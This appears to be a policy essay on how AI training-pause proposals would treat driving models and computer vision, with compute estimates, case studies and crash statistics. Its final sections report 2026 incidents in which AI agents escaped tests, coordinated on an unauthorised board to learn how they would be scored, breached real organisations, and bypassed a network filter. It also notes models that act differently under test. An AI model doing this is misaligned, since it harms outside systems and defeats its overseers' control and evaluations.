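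The same update put a second cluster, Cortex 2, at more than 130,000 equivalents, including capacity Tesla still expected to install. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists both clusters as in production but gives their size in megawatts. It adds that Cortex 2 supports software for humanoid robots as well as vehicles.

These figures describe what Tesla could do in one run, but Tesla's updates do not give the FLOP of any actual run. A company rarely gives a whole cluster to one model for a month, because its engineers also use the chips for smaller experiments, simulation and labelling data. So the calculation doesn't establish that anyone has trained a driving model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

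A rough estimate from the size of models and archives gives a smaller number. By the 6 × N × D rule, a model with 15 billion parameters, the size of GAIA-3, would pass 10²⁴ FLOP after about 11 trillion pieces of data. Baniodeh and colleagues' archive of 447,000 hours contains about 1.6 billion seconds of driving. If a developer had camera video of all those hours and divided each second into 7,000 pieces, one pass through the archive would supply that much data. This combination is hypothetical, and video models don't follow the rule exactly. Still, the estimate suggests that a large driving run could plausibly reach MIRI's ceiling while remaining well below PauseAI's.

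Training runs for driving models will probably grow. Baniodeh and colleagues found that their planner's error fell steadily as they added computation, along the same kind of mathematical curve as the error of language models, and that its driving in simulation improved too. With ten times the computation, the best planner would have about four times as many parameters and train on two to three times as much data. Hwang and colleagues found that EMMA was still improving when they trained it on all 203,000 hours of their driving data. A company therefore has no technical reason to stop just below a threshold.

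The limits on parameters matter much less for driving. Baniodeh and colleagues estimate that, at equal training computation, the best language model is about 50 times larger than the best planner. The limit of 10¹² parameters proposed by PauseAI would therefore be unlikely to affect a planner, even one that exceeded PauseAI's FLOP limit.

### Three cases

A developer might train a small traffic-light detector for camera images, with 100 million parameters, from scratch on 10 billion small image patches. That would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about four hours. The detector would fall below every threshold, so it would need no exemption.

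A large driving model trained from scratch does need an exemption if the rule is based on computation alone. Suppose training takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the full 30 days on the 50,000-chip cluster. Officials could exempt the model because of its use or because of its abilities. The use is easy to state, but some developers may want one model for several uses. An exemption for self-driving vehicles would cover only part of the purpose of a model trained to control both cars and humanoid robots. An abilities test would avoid that problem because it wouldn't depend on what the developer plans to sell.

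Officials should judge a model's abilities by testing it, not by the terms its developer uses. Waymo calls its driving models "specialized foundation models", and Hwang and colleagues call a version of EMMA a "generalist", meaning that it does many driving tasks. Neither term shows that a model meets California's definition of a foundation model. An evaluator would have to test the model on tasks outside driving.

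A driving model adapted from a general-purpose parent is the hardest of the three to classify. It is used for driving, but it may still have some of its parent's chatbot abilities, because fine-tuning on road data doesn't necessarily remove them. Some tests would also depend on details that have little to do with danger. A network that outputs steering angles doesn't meet the EU's ordinary condition on output, but EMMA arguably does, because its developers chose to write positions as text. The Waymo World Model also meets the condition, because it turns text into video. If either model used more than 10²³ FLOP in training, its provider would probably have to rely on the European Commission's exception for models without significant generality.

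Officials would also have to decide how to count computation when a driving model is built from an existing parent model. Suppose the parent took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and a driving company adds 10²² FLOP of fine-tuning, one twenty-thousandth as much. If officials count the parent's computation, the driving model exceeds every threshold although the driving company did very little training. If they count only the new computation, the company can continue, but so can a company that improves the parent's general abilities while claiming to work on driving. Repeated retraining also complicates the count. Waymo's software flags poor driving, and its engineers retrain the models and test them in simulation before release. Monthly runs of 2 × 10²² FLOP would add up to 10²³ in five months, so a rule would have to specify whether such runs count separately or together.

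A model can also depend on a general-purpose model without inheriting its parameters. Hwang and colleagues used Gemini to write some of the scene descriptions on which they trained EMMA's reasoning. Through distillation, a student model that starts with random parameters can acquire abilities from a teacher descended from Gemini. An ancestry test that counts all such help could cover much of the driving industry, but developers can use distillation to avoid a test that counts only inherited parameters.

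The best arrangement is probably to exempt the adaptation of a general-purpose model for driving and keep the original model under the general rule. The driving company could fine-tune an existing model up to a stated amount of computation, and evaluators would test the model's general abilities before and after. If it had improved at driving but not at programming or biology, the work would pose little of the risk that the pause was meant to reduce. Any driving model derived from a general-purpose one would need these tests, but its origin alone wouldn't be grounds for forbidding it.

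### When the parent can no longer be renewed

Under that arrangement, a company could keep adapting the last parent model trained before the pause but could not get a newer one. Waymo, for example, could keep fine-tuning existing versions of Gemini for its slow, reasoning component and Genie for its simulator, but it would not get any improvements Google would otherwise have made to either model.

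Hwang and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how much a parent model helps. They trained EMMA on nuScenes, a public dataset with about six hours of training data, and measured how far its predicted positions were from the car's real ones over the next three seconds. When they started from random parameters, the average error was 0.37 metres. Starting from Gemini reduced it by about 14%, to 0.32 metres, and further training on Waymo's own driving data reduced that by about 9%, to 0.29 metres. Even without Gemini's training, EMMA matched one of the specialised systems in the comparison, though others did better.

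These results suggest that driving companies could manage without starting from a general-purpose model, with some loss in performance. They don't show how large the loss would be in traffic, because a path can differ from the recorded one and still be safe. The averages also mostly reflect ordinary drives, whereas Waymo values Gemini's knowledge mainly for rare events. A model that had never encountered a burning vehicle might score well on nuScenes and still respond badly to one on the road.

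A company could also switch to a different base model. Hwang and colleagues built a second version of EMMA on PaLI-X, another vision-language model, and tested it against the Gemini version on a Waymo planning benchmark. At five seconds ahead, the error was 0.797 metres with PaLI-X and 0.681 with Gemini, about 15% lower. After both versions had trained on Waymo's large driving dataset, the errors were 0.680 and 0.610, and the additional data had narrowed the gap to about 10%. PaLI-X and Gemini differ in design as well as quality, so this is only weak evidence of how much a driving system would gain from a newer Gemini over an older one.

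Keeping an old parent model would probably cause few problems at first. Fine-tuning can train a model to recognize a new road sign or a new type of scooter. But fine-tuning may not be enough if the parent has a deeper fault, such as regularly misjudging objects in fog, or if a new generation of sensors produces data unlike anything the parent has processed. The company would then have good safety reasons to ask for a new parent.

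Officials would find that request hard to grant. A renewed Gemini would be a new frontier model, and even if Google trained it for driving, other people could use it to write software or plan cyberattacks. Google could promise to reserve it for Waymo, but the model would have the same abilities, and someone might steal it. A driving exemption that extended to parent models would therefore permit the training that the pause was supposed to stop.

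The company could instead train a narrower parent model from scratch on road video alone, but it would probably lose some breadth. Waymo argues that simulators trained only on a company's road recordings learn from limited experience, whereas Genie 3 learned from an extremely large and varied set of videos and can therefore depict events that Waymo's cars have never encountered. Adding more kinds of video would recover some of that breadth, but it would also make the narrow model more like Genie. A drafter who wants to protect driving without allowing new general-purpose models has to accept that some driving systems will improve more slowly.

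### Vehicle approval and training

Driving already has its own regulators, who decide which vehicles may use the roads and under what conditions. In Europe, a manufacturer needs approval for a type of vehicle or system before selling it. The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* (2026) reports that the Netherlands approved Tesla's supervised driving software in April and that some other European countries followed. A vote on Europe-wide approval was still pending in October. Tesla also agreed to call the software Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

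In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, while states set many of the conditions for driverless services, so a company's service can differ from one city to another. In July, Tesla listed unsupervised taxi rides in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, but its service in the San Francisco Bay Area still used safety drivers. Authorities can withdraw permission after crashes.

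The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, mostly leaves vehicles to this separate system. Most of its requirements for high-risk AI, such as those on data quality and human oversight, don't apply directly to AI safety components covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws. Instead, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes AI rules under the vehicle laws. This treatment covers only the driving system, not a general-purpose model such as Gemini that a car company builds on.

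None of these approvals gives a developer permission to train a model. A vehicle authority examines how a car behaves and has little reason to ask whether the training run took 10²³ or 10²⁵ FLOP. It also has no particular expertise in judging whether a driving model's parent model could help someone make a pathogen. A training pause, in turn, would not by itself withdraw an approval. Because driving is inference, a fleet could keep running its existing software while its developer waited for permission to train the next version. That version might then need a new approval before going on the road.

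A government could connect the two systems by giving training exemptions only to companies with approved vehicles. The approval would be some evidence that the company makes driving systems. But a new company has to train its model before it has anything to submit to the vehicle authority, so without a separate provision for newcomers, the exemption would protect companies that already have approved vehicles from new competitors.

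## Computer vision as a test of the line

Driving systems at least share a purpose, whereas computer vision is a technique. The term covers programs as different as a wildlife camera that recognises badgers and a model that makes a film from a written description. PauseAI's assurance that it would leave image recognition alone therefore covers only part of the field.

### Four kinds of vision model

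A classifier assigns a picture to a category, and a detector also marks where each object is. Most of these models are small. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes models that identify British animals in photographs from wildlife cameras. The researchers started from DINOv2, an image model from Meta, and adapted it in about 44 minutes on one graphics card. Even an H100 running at full speed would perform less than 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in that time. That excludes the compute Meta used to train DINOv2.

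Detectors can also be much larger. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model that outlines every object matching a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and follows those objects through a video. Training used 172,000 chip-hours on A100s, which are about a third as fast as H100s, and 86,000 chip-hours on H200s, which are about as fast as H100s at this arithmetic. If the chips achieved 40% of their top speed, as assumed above for Tesla's cluster, training took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

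An image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, known as features, that describe its contents. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained one with 6.7 billion parameters, mostly on 1.7 billion images from public Instagram posts. They did this without labels, by having two versions of the network process different crops of the same image and pushing the features from one towards those from the other. The run took 61,440 H100-hours, or roughly 10²³ FLOP.

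Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL are vision-language models, the kind that Waymo and Nvidia adapted for driving. Developers often do not report clearly how much computation went into such models, so outside groups have to estimate it, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains.

Image and video generators usually work from a written request. *Anchored Video Generation* (2025) lists the image generator Qwen-Image at 20 billion parameters and uses a 5-billion-parameter version of the video generator Wan 2.2. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) tests a larger version of Wan 2.2, with 14 billion. A model with few parameters can still have a large training run, because video supplies an enormous amount of data. With chips running at half their top speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 560,000 H100-hours, nine times as many as DINOv3's training took.

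| Kind | Example | Training FLOP | Compute test | Generality test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | British wildlife model | Under 3 × 10¹⁸, without DINOv2's training | Below every limit | Specialised |
| Detector | SAM 3 | About 2 × 10²³ | Needs approval under the MIRI draft; far below PauseAI's limit | Specialised |
| Encoder | DINOv3 | About 10²³ | Same as SAM 3 | General for images only |
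| Vision-language model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unpublished, probably above 10²⁵ | Probably over PauseAI's limit | General |
| Generator | Wan 2.2 | Unpublished | Depends on the run | Disputed |

DINOv3 is hard to place because estimates of its training computation fall on both sides of 10²³ FLOP, the figure above which the EU may treat a model as general-purpose and the MIRI draft's ceiling for post-training. At 40% of the chips' top speed, its 61,440 chip hours come to 8.8 × 10²² FLOP. At 50%, the rate *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (2026) assumes when it converts computation into chip hours, they come to 1.1 × 10²³. The 6 × N × D rule gives 1.5 × 10²³, since the model processed about 3.7 million image patches in each of a million steps. The EU's condition on output would exclude DINOv3 anyway, but a rule based on computation alone would have to specify which method to use.

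A rule would also have to specify whether it covers the final run or the whole project. Siméoni and colleagues estimate that the whole project took roughly 9 million chip hours, almost 150 times as many as the final run. If those were all H100 hours at 40% of top speed, the project would have used about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than PauseAI's limit for a single model. Most proposals count each run separately, so they would leave out nearly all of this work.

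### General for images, but unable to plan

Siméoni and colleagues describe DINOv3 as a "universal visual encoder", with some justification. They kept its parameters fixed and trained small networks to use its features. With these networks, the same encoder could detect objects, outline regions of a scene and estimate the height of trees from overhead images. On several of these tasks, it beat systems that other researchers had specially fine-tuned.

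DINOv3 cannot plan a journey or write a computer program. It was trained to produce features that stay consistent across different views of an image, and it never had to write a sentence or choose an action. It outputs numbers that describe the image, and these cannot express a plan. Siméoni and colleagues also aligned the features with text, so a program can score how well a caption fits an image, but DINOv3 still cannot write the caption.

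A generality test therefore has to specify the range of tasks it counts. DINOv3 is very general if officials count tasks within vision, but specialised if they count different kinds of intellectual work. The second reading fits the 2023 letter's concerns better. Generators are harder to judge. Researchers now test whether video generators can predict what will happen next in a scene, which is part of planning, so a generator that counts as specialised today may count as general after a few more rounds of training.

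An exemption for encoders would have some effect on general-purpose models too. Developers use encoders in vision-language models and can connect a new encoder to an existing language model with comparatively little training. The result would mainly be a chatbot that interprets images better. That risk seems acceptable if the pause still covers the language model itself, which provides most of the ability to plan and write code.

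Exempting all of computer vision would be a much larger concession. Most frontier models now accept images. *WorldReasonBench*, for instance, used GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash to judge generated videos. Many of the same parameters in such a model help it read a chart and write a program, so a government cannot pause the language part and exempt the vision part. A laboratory could truthfully describe its next frontier model as a vision system and claim the exemption.

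Specialised and general-purpose models can also work together without further training. SAM 3 handles only simple phrases, so Carion and colleagues paired it with vision-language models that turn a complicated request into simple ones. When they replaced an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL with a 235-billion-parameter version, the combined system's score on a test of finding objects from descriptions rose from 68.6 to 73.9, although SAM 3 had not changed. A pause on general-purpose models would stop further gains of this kind, even if SAM 3 were fully exempt.

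### A hospital group's scan reader

Suppose a hospital group trains a model from scratch to mark possible tumours, which a radiologist then checks. The model has 300 million parameters. The group divides each of its ten million images into 1,000 patches and runs them all through the model ten times. Training takes about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule.

Later, the radiologists want software that also compares a scan with earlier ones, uses the patient's notes and drafts a report. The group rebuilds its scan reader on an existing vision-language model with 70 billion parameters, which took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It fine-tunes this model in two passes over ten million examinations, each containing about 2,000 tokens of image and text. The fine-tuning adds about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the original model. The hospitals still use the model only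 for scans.

| Rule | Trained from scratch | Rebuilt on a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's proposal | No pause | Pause if officials count the parent's computation or abilities; otherwise probably needs approval, because it has more than a billion parameters |
| MIRI draft, as in Scher and colleagues | No approval needed | Needs approval, but is below the post-training ceiling |
| EU test | Outside | Parent is general-purpose; the hospitals do not become its provider |
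| California and New York | Outside | Outside, because the total is below 10²⁶ |
| Anthropic's framework | No duties | No duties for the hospitals, unless they meet the revenue or spending test |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Not relevant | Not relevant, unless AI agents develop it |

The two scan readers fare most differently under PauseAI's proposal. It explicitly spares image recognition for diagnosing cancer, which is exactly what the first one does. The second also writes text, and it may still be able to write software or answer questions about chemistry. Officials could reasonably refuse to call it narrow, even though it serves the same patients and purpose as the first.

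Under the MIRI draft, the second version is the first for which the hospitals would have to deal with inspectors. They would have to describe their training data, which come from patients' records. Scher and colleagues anticipate this difficulty and intend logging and other oversight to prevent unauthorised disclosure of personal health information. The hospitals would still have to reconcile an inspection by American and Chinese officials with their own country's privacy law. An exemption for medical technology could make approval easier, but it wouldn't necessarily remove the inspection.

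There is a good argument for allowing the rebuild. The parent model had its general abilities before the hospitals began training it, and 1.7 × 10²² FLOP of training on scans is unlikely to add dangerous new ones. If anyone can download the parent, stopping the hospitals would not protect people from it. The arrangement suggested above for driving, with tests before and after fine-tuning, would also suit the hospitals.

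The hospitals could also choose an option between the two versions and build on an image encoder, which would improve the scan reader without giving it a chatbot's abilities. *UltraBench 2* (2026) tests four smaller versions of one such encoder, DINOv3, with 86 million to 307 million parameters, on ultrasound images. According to Meta's *Introducing DINOv3*, Orakl Oncology and the French engineering school CentraleSupélec train DINO on images of organoids, miniature organs grown in a laboratory, to help predict how patients will respond to cancer treatment.

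Whether a medical encoder should learn from medical images or ordinary photographs probably depends on the task. Siméoni and colleagues trained one DINOv3 model on 493 million satellite images and compared it with the model trained on web images. The satellite version estimated tree heights across France more accurately, with an average error of 2.02 metres rather than 2.17. The web version was slightly better on average at classifying satellite images and outlining objects in them. If the same is true of medical scans, some scan-reading systems would benefit from a large encoder trained on medical images. Training one of DINOv3's size would need approval under the MIRI draft, while PauseAI would probably allow it after a simpler review.

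A pause on general-purpose models would therefore delay automatic report-writing more than tumour detection. The hospitals could keep improving their detector, and radiologists could keep writing the reports themselves.

### The facial-recognition pauses

Restrictions on facial recognition have mostly targeted its use. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 on 14 May 2019 to ban the police and other city departments from using it, according to KQED's *San Francisco Bans Police, Municipal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). It was the first American city to do so. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traces the ordinance to the false arrest of Denise Green after a number-plate reader misread her plate. She sued and received $495,000 from the city. A very small vision system can do serious harm when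 police act on its mistakes.

The ban stopped little that was happening at the time. The police had tried facial recognition between 2013 and 2017 but were no longer using it, according to TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*. The ban covered only city departments, so businesses and residents could keep cameras that recognise faces, and developers could keep training facial-recognition models and selling them to other customers.

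More than seven years later, the ban's practical effect is disputed. 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026) argues that the ban has become ineffective because of Proposition E, a measure passed in March 2024 that weakened the city's limits on surveillance and expanded police powers. This is a local critic's judgement of the ban's effect, not a report that it was formally repealed.

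Three companies restricted their own sales in June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd by a police officer. Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its image-analysis service, to give Congress time to pass rules. Organisations that rescue trafficking victims or look for missing children could still use it. The moratorium didn't cover training, so Amazon could keep improving the software.

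Congress passed no substantial law that year. MIT Technology Review's *We could see federal regulation on face recognition* (2021) reported that 40 advocacy groups demanded a permanent ban shortly before the moratorium was due to end. Amazon then extended the moratorium indefinitely, according to the ACLU (2021), an American civil liberties organisation. It is unclear whether Amazon still applies it. The company still sells Rekognition, and AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes* describes only the closure of two features to new customers in April 2026.

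Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to police until regulations were in place, while IBM dropped its "general purpose" facial-recognition tools, according to AI Business (2021). Microsoft's decision left it free to train models and sell them to other customers. IBM's decision came closer to a pause on development, because a company has less reason to train models for products it no longer sells. Both decisions were still in place in May 2021, but their present status is uncertain.

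These decisions probably had a limited effect on policing. Pisani reported for Cheddar in May 2021 that most police departments bought their face-scanning technology from lesser-known firms. Those firms had no obligation to follow Amazon, so a department that lost access to Rekognition could buy from one of them.

### Pausing a use and pausing training

A pause on use can stop a system that already exists. Training a face-matching model with 100 million parameters on 40 million photographs, each split into 200 patches, takes about 10²⁰ FLOP over twenty passes through the data. That is far below every compute limit in the proposals. Even if a training pause covered the model, police could keep using the finished version, whereas a ban on police use would stop them the day it took effect.

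Restrictions on use can also distinguish between customers, which a limit on training can't do because the same finished model could serve all of them. Amazon, for example, refused to serve police departments but continued to serve groups searching for missing children.

However, a pause on use does little about a model that is dangerous before anyone sells it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 did so during testing, when they had no customers whose use a government could restrict. Someone could also steal a model and ignore any conditions on its use. A training pause keeps developers from creating such a model if officials set the limit low enough.

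Drafters of a use ban also have to anticipate harmful uses. SAM 3 can follow a person through a short video without recognising the face, so a ban that mentions only facial recognition might not cover it. A compute limit does not depend on predicting uses, but it would stop SAM 3 only if officials set it below about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and a limit that low would also stop many harmless models.

A ban on use and a pause on training leave a government in different positions when they end. Developers could keep improving facial recognition throughout San Francisco's ban, so if the city lifted the ban, the police could buy much better software than they had tested in 2017. After a training pause, developers would have to carry out their postponed runs before anyone could use the resulting models, although better algorithms might shorten those runs.

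The effect of a voluntary pause also depends on how many other companies can supply the same product. Many firms can afford to train a face matcher, so police still had plenty of alternatives after the three companies withdrew. Far fewer can afford a frontier training run, so an agreement among a handful of laboratories could delay the most capable general-purpose models, at least for a while.

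## Whether it is consistent to pause language models and spare cars

Under most of the proposals described above, a company whose cars had killed someone could go on training its driving model, while a laboratory would have to stop training a chatbot for fear of what a later version might do. Critics can reasonably call this inconsistent. Set out in steps, their argument runs as follows:

1. Danger to people justifies a pause on training an AI system.
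2. Driving systems have already killed people.
3. Equally dangerous systems should get equal treatment.
4. A pause should therefore cover driving systems, or it should leave language models alone too.

Among people who accept this argument, those alarmed by road deaths may want to add cars to the pause, while those who dislike pauses will want to drop it altogether. In both cases, the argument's conclusion is true if its premises are.

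### Whether any danger to people is enough

Advocates of a pause have usually given narrower reasons than "danger to people", which would also cover ladders and surgery. In the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, Stuart Russell, who advised on the 2023 letter, says that developers had built a powerful technology before governments had regulated it. He wanted a pause on developing and releasing still more powerful models so that regulation could catch up. He says that people misread the letter as a ban on AI research.

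Russell's reason partly supports sparing cars, because vehicles already have regulators. It applies better in Europe, where vehicles need approval before sale, than in the United States, where the federal regulator often acts only after crashes. His reason is also somewhat weaker for language models now that European and American laws cover the largest ones, although none of the laws described above requires official approval before a training run.

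David Manheim (2023), in *What's in a Pause?*, proposed an international moratorium that would leave existing systems in use and stop only more dangerous ones. Developers could go ahead if they reasonably demonstrated that a system was low-risk, though he conceded that it was unclear how. The only driving systems he named as unacceptable were ones that target pedestrians, which he said would already be illegal to use. He did not support any of the temporary pauses then proposed, because they lacked clear criteria and nobody could enforce them. Instead, he wanted countries to pass laws banning systems larger than GPT-4 from 2025 unless an international body had reviewed them.

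Manheim also argued that AI was already an emergency, citing harms that existing systems had caused or made possible. One example was a drug-design model used in a proof of concept to show how AI could help someone create chemical weapons. Tom McGrath, a commenter on his essay, objected that such harms came from specialised models, so pausing frontier language models would not prevent them. Manheim replied that governments need to track computation for both kinds of model.

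His reply is a better defence of monitoring than of a pause. Even if a government tracked every chip in the country, what a chemistry program did would not be a reason to stop a language model. As McGrath's objection shows, advocates who cite harm from specialised systems as a reason to stop general-purpose ones are open to the charge of inconsistency unless they explain why the specialised systems may continue. The charge doesn't apply to advocates who rely only on the risks of more capable general-purpose models.

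### Deaths and halts on the road

Driving systems have killed people. The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car happened on 18 March 2018, when an Uber vehicle hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The safety driver was watching a programme on her phone. Uber stopped testing on public roads until December.

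In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change their software. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

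Both halts kept cars off the road, but neither prevented the company from training models on data it had already recorded. Each halt also applied to only one company, and Waymo kept carrying passengers in San Francisco after Cruise stopped.

Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake under a person's supervision, account for more deaths. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes where it suspected such a system was in use. About two dozen people died in those crashes, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026).

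NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's most detailed review, which covered 956 crashes in which Autopilot, Tesla's older system, had allegedly been in use. Investigators excluded 377 because they could not determine what had happened, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was unrelated or not fully engaged. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path, and 14 people died. In 109 crashes, investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard, and in 59 of those it was five seconds or more.

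NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to add controls, and NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked. So these deaths resulted from both the software and inattentive drivers. A better driving model, or a camera that detected when the driver looked away, might have prevented some of them.

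Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving, is also under investigation. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the software either failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired or warned the driver only just before impact. The agency is separately examining 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights, and these reports include 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

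In some crashes, it is unclear whether the software was driving. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman, the driver told the sheriff's office that driver assistance had been on. Tesla's head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, replied that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, The Straits Times reports. In October, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

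### How driving systems compare with people

Researchers need the number of miles driven and a fair human benchmark, as well as a count of deaths, to tell whether a driving system is more dangerous than the person it replaces.

The best evidence concerns Waymo. In the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) examined 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody behind the wheel, up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and human crashes from police records, and matched the two by location, road type and vehicle type. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes that caused injuries, set off airbags or involved suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes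 was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo did not do significantly worse than people in any of the eleven crash types.

Waymo's own researchers carried out that study, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide one in *Rise of the machines*, written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. Their main difficulty was that companies have to report even minor scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The three researchers therefore read the accounts of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police.

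Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Even for Waymo, the researchers had to rely on mileage the company supplied.

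*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Intersection collisions and single-vehicle crashes fell especially sharply in Waymo's earlier studies, and the new comparison is consistent with those results. But the mix of crash types cannot show whether the total number of crashes rose or fell.

Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. The comparison leaves out freeways. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths separately. At a rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance, and chance could easily change that number by one or two.

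Tesla makes similar claims on weaker evidence. It says that cars using Full Self-Driving travel 6,006,200 miles per major collision, against 660,164 for the average US driver, which would make the system about nine times safer. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) notes that no outsider has audited these numbers, and that Teslas driven by people with active safety features on travel 2,031,221 miles per major collision. By Tesla's own figures, cars using the system therefore travel about three times as far per major collision as comparable cars without it. This comparison still measures the software together with an attentive driver, who may take over before a crash. NHTSA also found in 2024 that Tesla did not learn of every Autopilot crash, because it mostly received data when an airbag or similar device had fired. Only 18% of police-reported crashes involve airbags.

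The premise about deaths is therefore true of driving systems as a group, but it doesn't support a single policy for all of them. Waymo's record would be a poor reason to stop its cars, since the human drivers they replace crash more often. Tesla's record doesn't show that its systems crash more often than human drivers, because nobody has a reliable crash rate for them. A government acting on the driving evidence would have to treat the two companies differently.

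### What AI agents did in 2026

Language models now have a record of incidents as well. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI found that a swarm of its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, investigated independently and reported that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose was apparently to find out how the test would be scored.

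On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported.

These incidents can be compared with the driving record by how well developers kept control of their systems. The developers of the language-model agents did badly. Their agents acted outside the limits set for them, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Driving systems have had delays too. According to NHTSA, Tesla reported a fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on a relevant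 software update the next day.

The two records cannot be compared by rate. Driving researchers can divide crashes by miles, but there is no agreed unit for agents, and counting hours, tasks or copies of a model would each give a different rate. There is also no human benchmark, because nobody has measured how often human security testers given the same task would attack a company outside the task's scope. The developers discovered and disclosed several of these incidents themselves, so the real number may be higher.

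Cars also have the more severe record, since they have killed people, while the known damage from the agents was to computer systems. That is a good reason to take road deaths seriously now, but it does not settle whether frontier training is safe, because the fear is about models that developers have not built yet. The break-ins are evidence that current agents can get out of test environments and act on real systems, but not that a later model would use the same skills to kill anyone.

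### Why a pause might treat the two differently

Advocates of a pause can accept that cars have killed more people than rogue agents and still argue that the dangers differ. Their argument is that the harm from a driving system is bounded, observable and reversible, while the harm from a more capable general-purpose model may be none of these.

The harm is bounded because a car can only hurt people in it or near it. A faulty driving model may cause hundreds of crashes, but it cannot copy itself to another company's computers or help a stranger make a pathogen. The harm is observable because a serious crash happens in public and leaves wreckage, witnesses and usually a police report. It is reversible in the sense that a company or a government can take the cars off the road, as Uber and California did, which stops further deaths but does not undo earlier ones.

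A general-purpose model can do many kinds of harm in many places at once. If someone steals its parameters, the developer can't switch off the thief's copies. Evaluators may miss a dangerous ability, particularly if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Regulators can learn about driving systems from each crash, but waiting for similar evidence about the worst outcomes from AI could mean acting too late, because there might be no clear sign that a model could cause a catastrophe until it caused one.

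This is a good reply, though it somewhat understates the risk from driving systems. Harm can extend beyond one car, because every vehicle with the same software shares its faults. NHTSA's inquiry into poor visibility now covers about 3.2 million Teslas, Digital Trends reports. Human drivers make mistakes individually, but a bad update, or an attacker who got into the update system, could affect a whole fleet at once. The harm would still be limited to those vehicles and whatever they could reach.

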